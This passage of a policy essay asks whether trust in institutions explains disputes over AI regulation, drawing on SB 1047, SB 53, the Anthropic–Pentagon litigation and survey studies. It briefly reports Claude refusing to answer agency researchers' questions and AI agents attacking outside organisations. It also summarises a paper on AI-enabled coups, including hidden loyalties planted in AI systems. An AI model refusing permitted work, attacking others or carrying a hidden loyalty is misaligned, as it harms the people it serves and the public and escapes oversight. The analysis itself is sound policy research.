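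The order reversed between the two surveys, but no country was in both, so the change isn't evidence of a trend. The 2026 countries, which include Bangladesh, Ghana and Peru, are mostly middle-income, and Pew has found that people in such countries tend to see China more favourably than people in rich ones do. If 50 percent of people trusted China in every middle-income country and 25 percent in every rich one, a survey of rich countries one year and middle-income countries the next would show trust in China doubling even if nobody had changed their mind.

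The results suggest a trust prior, meaning that people draw on their earlier opinion of a country when deciding whether to trust it on AI. In Peru, 57 percent of those who viewed China favourably trusted it on AI, compared with 26 percent of those who didn't. However, the survey can't show which opinion came first.

### Who would control the government's AI?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) gives reasons to distrust the part of the state that Aschenbrenner trusts most. Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate. If an illegal order must pass through ten officers, each with a 30 percent chance of refusing, there is only about a 3 percent chance that all ten obey. Replacing the officers with an AI system that answers to one person removes the chance that they refuse.

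"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways people could use AI to seize power. Leaders could openly build AI workforces loyal to themselves, someone could hide a loyalty in systems that others rely on, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems for its own use. Company heads could do this as well as presidents, so leaving AI in private hands would not fully remove the risk. The paper's suggested remedies include audits for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems. A supporter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposed government AI project could adopt them, but would then be relying more on the project's design and less on centuries of American practice.

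### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Mass surveillance and weapons that kill without a human decision, the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow, are obvious tools for the kind of takeover that Davidson and his colleagues fear. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts of the case. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used special versions of Claude since March 2025 under terms that barred both uses. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing that existing law did not anticipate AI surveillance and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

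On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to comply. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military contractors, or use the Defense Production Act to compel its services. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

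The Pentagon has a serious argument that an elected government should decide how its armed forces fight, and that a commander can't plan around software whose supplier might object. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute says that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a vendor of critical software creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Anyone who agreed with Aschenbrenner that a chief executive should not command such weapons has some reason to side with the Pentagon.

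Anthropic's supporters reply that the department could have bought from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. They can also point to OpenAI, whose Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast. The terms may differ, but the fact that Anthropic set limits can't fully explain the penalty.

Courts reached opposite results under the two laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, holding that the penalties were unlawful retaliation for speech. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it could not "trust" a company that criticised it in the press. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C.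 Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this second law as requiring no bad motive, so it was enough that Claude might prove unreliable. The court cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions. The district court had found that the refusals involved a commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

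Much of the courts' disagreement was therefore about which part of trust was legally relevant. Anthropic's motives mattered under the first law, while doubts about how its product would perform were enough under the second.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had planned to move all its classified work off Claude by that month. Yet by December 1 Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos 5.2, its cybersecurity model, to approved US public-sector security teams through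 a government cloud service, according to *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026).

The dispute embarrassed long-time advocates of government control of AI, because critics said they had now got what they asked for. Rob Wiblin, who counts himself among those advocates, answers in 80,000 Hours' *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026) that wanting public oversight of frontier AI doesn't commit anyone to supporting a government that strong-arms a company over surveillance. His distinction is sound, but a licensing office would also answer to a president, and companies could fear its power in the same way.

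The national-security camp was also divided. Seventeen former senior officials who served under both parties asked the appeals court to reconsider its Anthropic ruling. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they warned developers won't adopt safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

If they are right, abuse of state power can raise the risk of catastrophe as well as harm one company, so it should be counted in h, the failure harm. Suppose the episode persuades Ruth that a licensing office under a hostile president would add eight points to the risk instead of three. The trust she needs to support the bill would rise from 0.375 to about 0.62, and with trust of 0.6 she would narrowly oppose it. She might think eight points too many if she expected courts to stop the worst abuses,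 but the two courts that examined this episode reached opposite conclusions within a month.

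## California's SB 1047 as a test of the trust explanation

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a real bill about the same danger as Ruth and Daniel's imaginary licensing bill, and many of its supporters and opponents explained their reasons in writing. If trust in institutions decides such disputes, it should predict who took which side, and who changed their mind in August 2024, when legislators removed the new state agency that the bill had relied on.

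### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. The final text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models that someone had made by training a covered model further, if that took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers would not have needed permission to train or release a model, so this was not licensing, but they would have had several duties:

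- Before training, a developer had to write a safety plan describing how it would test for "critical harms" and when it would shut the model down, and publish a redacted copy. Critical harms included mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.
- It had to be able to halt training and promptly shut down every copy of the model under its control. Copies that other people had downloaded fell outside this duty.
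- It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year, and it had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.
- It could not prevent or punish employees' reports to the attorney general or the labor commissioner about violations or unreasonable risks.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing could owe $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

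The bill divided trust among several institutions. Developers would have written their own plans, auditors would have checked them, and courts would have decided whether a developer had taken reasonable care. The existing Government Operations Agency could have changed the computing threshold each year with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, but could not have lowered the $100 million minimum. As a precaution against capture, the bill barred board members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated, although the governor would have appointed the board's executive officer and five of its members, and could have dismissed them.

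### What the August amendments changed

Earlier versions of the bill would have created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division. In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it would support the bill only if they amended it. It thought private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but it also thought the new agency would lack experience building frontier models and might, depending on its "opinions or political agenda", harm start-ups and independent developers.

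Wiener announced his amendments on August 15, and Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists them. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. The amendments dropped the planned Division and gave its three main jobs, updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors, to the Government Operations Agency. They also removed the threat of perjury prosecution over developers' safety statements and no longer named shutting down or deleting a model as remedies. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Courts already applied the reasonable care standard in negligence cases, so it left less for officials to invent.

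The amendments also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, but the final text still let the attorney general seek a court order earlier. Brookings therefore described the bill too narrowly when it said the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. In its August 21 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) called the power to seek earlier orders "a vector for overreach".

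Most of these changes addressed objections about the state's competence and motives. They did little to ease worries that companies would leave California or that China would catch up.

Anthropic changed its position without saying that it trusted officials more. It now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain, and it asked the state not to use the bill for unrelated goals, the abuse Dean Ball had imagined. In the model of Ruth and Daniel's dispute, the same level of trust can support a different conclusion when the bill changes. If the earlier figures for a 10 percent risk describe the first version, officials need more than a 37.5 percent chance of doing well to make it worth having. If the amendments cut the harm from failure from three points to one, and the share of the risk that the bill could remove from 50 to 40 percent, that threshold falls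 to 20 percent. Someone who gave California's officials a 30 percent chance throughout would have opposed the first version and supported the second.

Other critics changed their positions less. Four days after the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but said there were "still substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Anyone who had objected only to the new Division should have dropped the objection by then, though a determined critic could answer that the Government Operations Agency had inherited the Division's main powers.

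### Reasons the two sides gave

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern machine learning, supported the bill in a joint letter with Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Bengio also defended it in Fortune, where the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had attacked it. Elon Musk gave his view in a post on X. The former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders wrote an open letter. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, issued a statement the day after the amendments. ThePrint summarises the positions of OpenAI and Meta, and CoinGeek quotes a letter from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, made its case in a letter to Wiener on August 2. Newsom (2024) explained his veto in a message to the state senate.

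| Who | Position | Reason given | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | For | The next generation of AI poses severe risks, and companies should not grade their own homework | AI risk; distrust of companies |
| Hinton | For | The risks are real, and the bill balances them sensibly against the benefits | AI risk |
| Musk | For | The state should regulate AI like any other technology that could endanger the public | AI risk |
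| Kokotajlo and Saunders | For | They had lost trust that OpenAI would develop its systems safely and honestly | Distrust of a company |
| SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union | For | The most powerful models need safeguards against large-scale harm | AI risk |
| Anthropic | Against, then cautiously favorable | The risks are serious and private incentives inadequate, but officials might overreach | AI risk; distrust of companies and officials |
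| OpenAI | Against | The federal government should regulate AI, and the bill creates legal uncertainty | Trust in federal over state government; commercial interest |
| Meta | Against | The bill would make California a bad place to develop AI | Commercial interest |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | The new agency would have "unchecked discretion", and start-ups would bear high costs | Distrust of regulators; commercial interest |
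| Li | Against | The bill would hurt open-source and academic work and neglect bias and deepfakes | AI risk (present harms); researchers' interests |
| Pelosi | Against | The bill was well-intentioned but "ill informed", and small entrepreneurs and academics should lead in AI | Distrust of the bill's drafters; commercial interest |
| Lofgren | Against | Companies might move away or not release models in California | Commercial interest of the state |
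| Newsom | Vetoed it | Smaller models may be as dangerous, and the bill ignored how people use a model | AI risk |

Trust in some institution appears in six of the thirteen rows, but only Kokotajlo and Saunders relied on it alone. Supporters mostly talked about the danger of AI. Opponents seldom denied that danger, and Newsom said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. The two sides seem to have disagreed less about whether AI could cause a catastrophe than about whether this bill would help, as the trust explanation predicts. But people can doubt a bill because of its drafting or cost as well as because they distrust whoever enforces it.

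Nobody gave party politics as a reason for their position on the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists four sponsors, all Democrats, and Pelosi, Lofgren and Newsom are also Democrats, so party loyalty cannot explain the split. Local rivalry might have played a part. Reporters already expected Wiener to run for Pelosi's seat in Congress when she retired (he won it in November 2026), but there is no evidence that this affected her view of the bill.

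### Where trust fits and where it fails

Andreessen Horowitz seems to fit the trust explanation most clearly. In its letter, the firm compared the bill's thresholds to 1990s export controls, which banned sales of "supercomputers" to some countries and would cover today's smartphones. It preferred to rely on existing criminal laws against bioweapons and cyberattacks, and it called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil". These arguments match the distrust of regulators that Marc Andreessen had expressed in 2023.

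The same letter says the firm managed investments in nearly 100 AI developers, and several start-ups it funded had raised well over $100 million to train models. Its commercial interest would therefore explain its opposition just as well as distrust, and so would a belief that the bill would prevent hardly any harm. If the firm had mainly objected to the Division's discretion, its opposition should have softened once the amendments removed the Division, but Andreessen publicly thanked Newsom for the veto.

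The trust explanation partly fits the academics. Bengio's remark about homework expresses distrust of companies, and he had no AI company of his own to protect. Li was more worried that developers would stop sharing their models if they could be held responsible for what other people did with them, and she did not accuse officials of bad faith. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, World Labs, which gives her critics a commercial explanation, but many researchers with no such investor made the same argument about open models.

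The trust explanation fails for Musk. By August 2024 he had fought several federal regulators and announced that he would move his companies' headquarters from California to Texas, so his distrust of government should have led him to oppose the bill. He supported it, saying that it was a tough call and that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. His belief that AI is dangerous explains this better than trust does. Rivalry could also explain it, because he was suing OpenAI and his own AI company, xAI, was a competitor trying to catch up.

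Musk may have distrusted OpenAI more than he distrusted California, which would be consistent with the trust explanation. But if distrust of any institution counts, the explanation will fit everybody, since supporters of a rule distrust companies and opponents distrust the state. The explanation is testable only if its proponents specify in advance which institution will matter to each person.

The trust explanation fails in a different way for Anthropic. Its written doubts about state officials went further than OpenAI's preference for federal regulation, yet it came closer to supporting the bill. The heads of both companies had signed the same one-sentence statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Wiener had adopted many of Anthropic's proposed amendments, which explains some of the difference. Commercial interest may explain some too. Anthropic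 already had a safety policy similar to the one the bill required and called the compliance burden feasible for "companies like ours", so the law would have demanded more change from some of its rivals. A company could welcome that out of concern for safety or for commercial advantage.

SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 is hard to classify. AI copies of actors had been a central issue in the union's 2023 strike, and the bill did not address them. The strike may have left the union distrustful of companies that promise to use AI responsibly, as progressives often are in this debate. But an organisation that thought the risk was real would also be expected to support the bill.

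### Why the letters prove little

Lobbyists choose arguments they expect to persuade the reader. A firm that fears for its investments will therefore write to a governor about start-ups, China and the Constitution rather than its own potential losses. It may still believe these arguments, since people easily believe what suits them.

Stated reasons are stronger evidence when they go against the writer's interest. Anthropic's statement that the private sector lacks adequate incentives went against its interest because it invited regulation of Anthropic. OpenAI's call for federal regulation is weaker evidence. In May 2025 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he wanted a single light-touch federal framework, and warned against a patchwork of state laws and requiring government approval before a model's release. OpenAI may therefore have preferred federal rules in 2024 partly because it expected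 them to be mild.

Kokotajlo and Saunders had resigned from OpenAI, so their statement that they had lost trust in it is more credible than a company's account of its own motives. They pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for AI regulation but that his company opposed SB 1047.

### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model, without considering whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence and cited the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. He began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

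Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. Like SB 1047, it defines frontier models by a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations and says little about everyday uses of AI. His main stated objection in 2024 should therefore have counted against SB 53 as well. But SB 53 demands less. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as a compromise that required transparency rather than regulatory control. Large developers must publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a company that had spent $200 million on computing would have faced a maximum of $20 million for a first violation.

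Several opponents of SB 1047 accepted the weaker law:

- Anthropic endorsed it before Newsom signed it.
- Meta called it a positive step.
- OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards agreement with federal rules.
- Li helped to lead an expert group that Newsom set up after the veto. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency and independent evaluation, which fits her earlier complaint, since she had objected to liability and shutdown duties.
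- Andreessen Horowitz praised some provisions for start-ups but still objected to a state regulating how companies develop models.

None of the companies said they had come to trust California's officials, but the rule had changed to one that requires little trust in them. They also had a tactical reason to accept it. Congress had just failed to ban state AI laws, so the companies could expect some state rules anyway and preferred mild ones.

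New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic spoke favorably of the New York law. Illinois then passed SB 315, and CalMatters describes both states' laws as similar to California's.

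A company gives up little by publicly approving a law that has already passed, and its political spending can be better evidence of its views. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. That makes it harder to believe that the fund's backers had come to support state regulation, although Brockman gave as an individual and OpenAI is a separate organisation.

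### The return of the kill switch

On September 18, 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked outside organisations, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety proposals with a panel of experts. The order also sped up two new laws on outside evaluators and AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. It did not require anyone to install a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

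The panel had four members, including Gillian Hadfield, who with Jack Clark had proposed private regulators. Its recommendations, which came out in November, go further than the bill Newsom vetoed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists them.

| | SB 1047 as passed (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Panel's proposals (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets safety rules | The developer, with a duty of reasonable care | The developer | The state sets minimum standards |
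| Outside checks | An annual audit by a firm the developer hires | None required | Continuing checks by licensed organisations, which the state might assign |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to do it | No requirement | The state could order it immediately |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | Usually 15 days | 48 hours |
| Result | Vetoed | Law | Needs new legislation |

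The panel's proposals also address distrust in several ways. To issue an emergency order, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk of losing control of a model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). A developer could ask a court to suspend the order, but the order would take effect in the meantime. The suggestion that the state should assign auditors responds to doubts about the auditors' motives. Rif Saurous of METR told state senators that auditors were under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies would keep working with them, according to CalMatters.

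Newsom may have changed his mind because he lost trust in the federal government. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), he accuses President Trump of leaving AI regulation to the companies and so "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". This fits his veto message, which said that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did not act. In 2024 he could point to a federal institute working on safety guidance, under an administration he supported.

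The timing of Newsom's reversal fits new evidence about AI better than distrust of the federal government. Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025, 20 months before Newsom acted, while the attacks by AI agents became public only in the summer of 2026. CalMatters attributes the reversal to growing public alarm. Newsom is also likely to run for president in 2028, and an AI policy that contrasts with Trump's would help him. New evidence about AI, distrust of the federal government and ambition all gave him reason to change position, so his reversal cannot show which was decisive.

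Anthropic's reaction may be more informative. Tino Cuéllar, its chief global affairs officer, who had co-led Newsom's earlier expert group with Li, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged by progress on issues such as independent evaluation, but his quoted remarks did not mention the shutdown power. In Anthropic's draft for Congress, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could halt a model, whereas California's officials could act first and defend the order in court afterwards. If Wiener's successors turn the panel's report into a bill, Anthropic's position on the shutdown power will show whether it still distrusts state officials as it did in July 2024.

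## Whether surveys show that trust predicts support for AI rules

The companies and politicians who took sides on SB 1047 chose their arguments for an audience. People answering an anonymous survey have less reason to do that, and researchers can ask thousands of them about trust, danger and regulation to see which answers correlate. Two recent studies did this for AI and reached different conclusions about trust.

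### Americans in 2023

Bullock and colleagues analysed a survey of about 1,100 American adults from mid-2023. On a seven-point scale, they measured support for slowing AI down through public campaigns or government regulation, and support for banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient machines. They also measured how much danger respondents saw in AI and how much they trusted governments, AI companies, and AI technologies such as chatbots.

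The researchers then tried to predict each person's support in three steps. Demographic details, political orientation and familiarity with AI explained 8 percent of the variation in support for slowing AI and 6 percent for bans. Adding the trust scores raised these figures to 28 and 20 percent, respectively, and adding perceived risk raised both to 46 percent.

The table gives the standardised effects. An effect of 0.49 means that two people who differ by one standard deviation in perceived risk, but are otherwise alike, differ by 0.49 standard deviations in predicted support.

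| Predictor | Slowing AI, without perceived risk | Slowing AI, with perceived risk | Bans, without perceived risk | Bans, with perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |

A one-standard-deviation increase in perceived risk is associated with about 0.76 points more support for slowing AI on a seven-point scale, compared with about 0.25 points for the same increase in trust in government. For the general public, this is evidence against the claim that trust matters more than beliefs about AI.

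The percentages at each step depend on the order in which the researchers added the predictors. Perceived risk has a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI, so it alone explains 36 percent of the variation, and all the other predictors together add only 10 points. Trust therefore seems to add 20 points if entered before perceived risk, but at most 10 if entered after it. The difference is variation that trust and perceived risk share, and a single survey can't show which of them is responsible for it.

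Trust in AI technologies also fits poorly with the other trust measures, because someone who says they trust chatbots is mostly expressing a belief about the technology. This score alone accounts for about 21 percent of the variation in support for slowing AI, so trust in institutions contributes less than the increase from 8 to 28 percent suggests.

### How trust in government changes sign

Before any adjustment, Americans' trust in government was almost uncorrelated with their support for slowing AI (−0.05, using a three-question trust score). With a single question about how far people trust governments, the correlation was −0.28, so more trusting people were less supportive of a slowdown. Trust in government is associated with more support for slowing AI only after adjusting for trust in companies and in AI technologies.

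This happens because people who trust one institution tend to trust others. Trust in government had a correlation of 0.50 with trust in AI companies and 0.39 with trust in AI technologies, and both of those go with less support for slowing AI. Leaving out the demographic details, the parts add up like this:

0.23 + (0.50 × −0.27) + (0.39 × −0.37) ≈ −0.05

The first number is the effect of trust in government itself. People who trust government usually trust companies and technologies too, and the other two numbers, which come from that trust, cancel out the first. People who trust government more than companies are therefore likely to want rules, while those who trust everybody see little need for them.

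The three-question score is also flawed, because two of its questions are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. That is close to q in the model of Ruth and Daniel's dispute, but it doesn't measure trust in governments' motives or honesty. A libertarian might answer that governments certainly have the power, yet believe they would abuse it. When the single question is used instead of the score, the effect of trust in government on support for slowing AI falls from 0.16 to 0.08.

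### Seven countries in 2025

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation, and the average answer was 5.3 out of 7. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw the reverse, with other characteristics held equal. People with high trust in government scored 0.12 points higher than those with low trust, and the gap for trust in technology firms was 0.13 points. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Left–right ideology made no clear difference either.

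Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a version of the analysis that counted only whether people agreed at all. In this version, people with high trust in technology firms were somewhat more likely to want regulation, the opposite of what Bullock and colleagues found. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Perceived risk explained only about 1 percent of the variation in support for regulation in this study (a raw correlation of 0.11). The gap in support between the most and least educated respondents (0.66 points) was as large as the gap between people who feared AI and people who welcomed it. Respondents who saw AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity supported regulation less than those who welcomed it, perhaps because people with no opinion about AI also have none about regulating it.

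Most of the study was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options whose features the researchers vary at random. It worked as follows:

1. Each person saw two proposals for regulating AI in one area, such as policing.
2. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.
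3. The person chose one proposal and rated both.
4. They did this nine times, three times each for the workplace, policing and warfare.

If people choose 53 percent of the proposals that come from government and 47 percent of those that come from firms, the six-point gap measures how much they care about who makes the rules. This is because the source of each proposal is assigned at random, so the other features balance out. People also don't have to explain their choices, which helps when they might not know their reasons or want to admit them.

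Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They preferred government to firms by only about three points, and international rules to national ones by about the same. The preference for government was strongest in China, at about ten points, while Brazilians slightly preferred firms.

Trust did affect who people wanted in charge. Those with more confidence in their government had a stronger preference for government authorities, while those with more confidence in technology firms still leaned towards government, but only slightly. These comparisons were also exploratory. They suggest that trust influences whom people want to write the rules more than whether they want any. That could still decide whether Ruth and Daniel support a bill that names a particular office.

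### Why the two studies differ

The most obvious difference between the surveys is their questions. Agreeing that AI requires regulation commits a person to very little. Sam Altman could have agreed with it in 2024, while OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Slowing AI down or banning some of it would cost companies far more, so someone who trusts the companies has a reason to object.

The surveys also asked about different kinds of trust. Bullock and colleagues asked about governments in connection with AI, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked how much confidence people had in their country's government in general. An American Democrat in December 2025 might have had almost no confidence in the Trump administration but still wanted a strong AI agency. If institutional trust means trusting an institution to do a particular task, Bullock and colleagues' question comes closer to measuring it.

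Combining seven countries could also hide an effect. Lundgren and Tallberg let average support differ by country but estimated a single effect of trust for all seven. If trust in government raised support by 0.4 points in three countries and lowered it by 0.3 in the other four, the average effect would be zero.

Bullock and colleagues may have overstated the effect of risk. Their questions about risk and bans all asked people to agree or disagree with statements, such as that AI is likely to cause human extinction. People who tend to agree with any survey statement would score high on both. The score for slowing AI included one statement worded the other way, which limits this problem, and the effect of risk on that score was smaller (0.49, against 0.59 for bans). Lundgren and Tallberg's risk question made people choose between opportunity and risk. The surveys were also two and a half years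 apart, and many people used AI for the first time in between, so nobody can separate the effect of that change from the effect of the different methods.

Neither study tested whether trust matters more at some levels of perceived risk than at others. In the model with a fixed failure harm, Ruth and Daniel disagree when the risk is 10 percent but agree when it is 2 or 50 percent. If a third of a survey's respondents held each of those beliefs, trust would decide the answer only for those who put the risk at 10 percent. An analysis that estimated only the average effect would find one a third as large as the effect in that group, and would not show that the other groups were unaffected.

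### Wanting rules from a government one distrusts

Distrust of a regulator can lead someone to oppose a licensing bill, but many distrustful people want more regulation. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared up to 57 countries and found that countries where people trust one another less make it harder to open a business. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of official steps required. Within countries, people who distrusted others were more likely to think competition harmful and to want the government to take more responsibility. Those who distrusted civil servants also disliked competition.

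To explain this, the economists built a model in which dishonest business owners harm other people, for instance through pollution, and dishonest officials take bribes. Suppose each person's business is worth between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and each dishonest owner's business causes harm of 1.5. If everybody is dishonest and there are no rules, everyone opens a business and the net result for society is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 per person.

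Suppose a business needs a permit, and officials sell permits for a bribe of 0.5, the price that earns them the most. Only the half of owners whose businesses are worth more than 0.5 will pay. Those businesses are worth 0.75 on average, so on average each leaves society worse off by 0.75, and the total for half the population is about −0.38. The country is still better off with these corrupt officials than without them. Banning private business would bring the total to zero, so people would want even stricter control. With these numbers, people would do better without permits only if more than about 63 percent of them were honest.

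In the licensing dispute's terms, this is weak capture with h below zero, so even someone who is sure the office will fail should support it.

The argument applies only partly to frontier AI. It assumes that every dishonest business does the same harm, so any obstacle helps. But the developers who could most easily afford bribes or lobbyists probably also have the most capable models. If most of the danger comes from those models, a corrupt office would stop small developers and let the most dangerous ones through, as Daniel fears. The link between distrust and regulation also disappeared among poor countries, and Aghion and colleagues say their results are consistent with distrust causing demand for regulation but don't prove it. They also think regulation can make people less trusting.

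In October 2026, the University of Southern California asked 2,980 Americans about AI and data centres. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports that 76 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. On data centres, 59 percent distrusted the national government and 71 percent did not trust big technology companies at all. At least 35 percent must therefore have wanted more AI regulation from a government they distrusted on data centres. The university calls distrust of the companies a key predictor of wanting regulation, but it gives only these percentages, which don't show whether people who distrust the companies are more likely than others to want it.

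Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 percent wanted more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less. Navigator also asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI:

| Body | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the industry | 48% |
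| A new federal agency, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

So at least a third of Americans wanted more regulation but did not put a new federal agency among their three choices. They may still trust such an agency, because they were asked only for their favourites. The preference for independent experts is hard to turn into a law, because someone, usually a government, has to appoint the experts and make their findings binding.

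In an AP-NORC poll that month, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Party loyalty does not explain the demand for rules well either, because more Democrats than Republicans wanted new federal rules in both the Navigator and the Southern California polls, even though a Republican administration would have enforced any such rules in 2026.

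None of these questions mentioned the cost or content of regulation, so the majorities show little about support for licensing or a pause. In the same Navigator poll, 21 percent put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. That was three times the share in December 2025, but far below the 61 percent who chose inflation and the cost of living.

### Whether trust works through beliefs about risk

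Both studies treat perceived risk and trust as separate, but distrust of regulators could make people less willing to believe that AI is risky. If so, some of the effect attributed to perceived risk would be due to trust.

In 2014 the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay used the term solution aversion for people's tendency to doubt a problem when they dislike the proposed solution. Among Republicans who read a scientific statement about rising temperatures, 22 percent accepted the forecast when it came with a proposal for government regulation, and 55 percent did when it came with a free-market policy. Democrats' answers didn't depend on the policy. In another experiment, supporters of gun control played down the danger of violent break-ins, so the tendency isn't confined to conservatives.

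Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, uses the term cultural cognition for people's tendency to form beliefs about facts that fit their group's values. People who prize individual freedom and established authority tend to doubt environmental dangers, because accepting them would justify restrictions on business. Kahan and his colleagues found in 2012 that Americans with more scientific knowledge and numerical skill were more divided over climate change than those with less. Knowledge seemed to help people defend the position their group already held.

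If Daniel's estimate of the risk depends on the remedy he expects, he might say 10 percent because he thinks a higher number would be used to justify a licensing office. He might say 20 percent if told that private insurers would handle the problem. Better evidence about AI would then affect his estimate less than a change in the proposed remedy.

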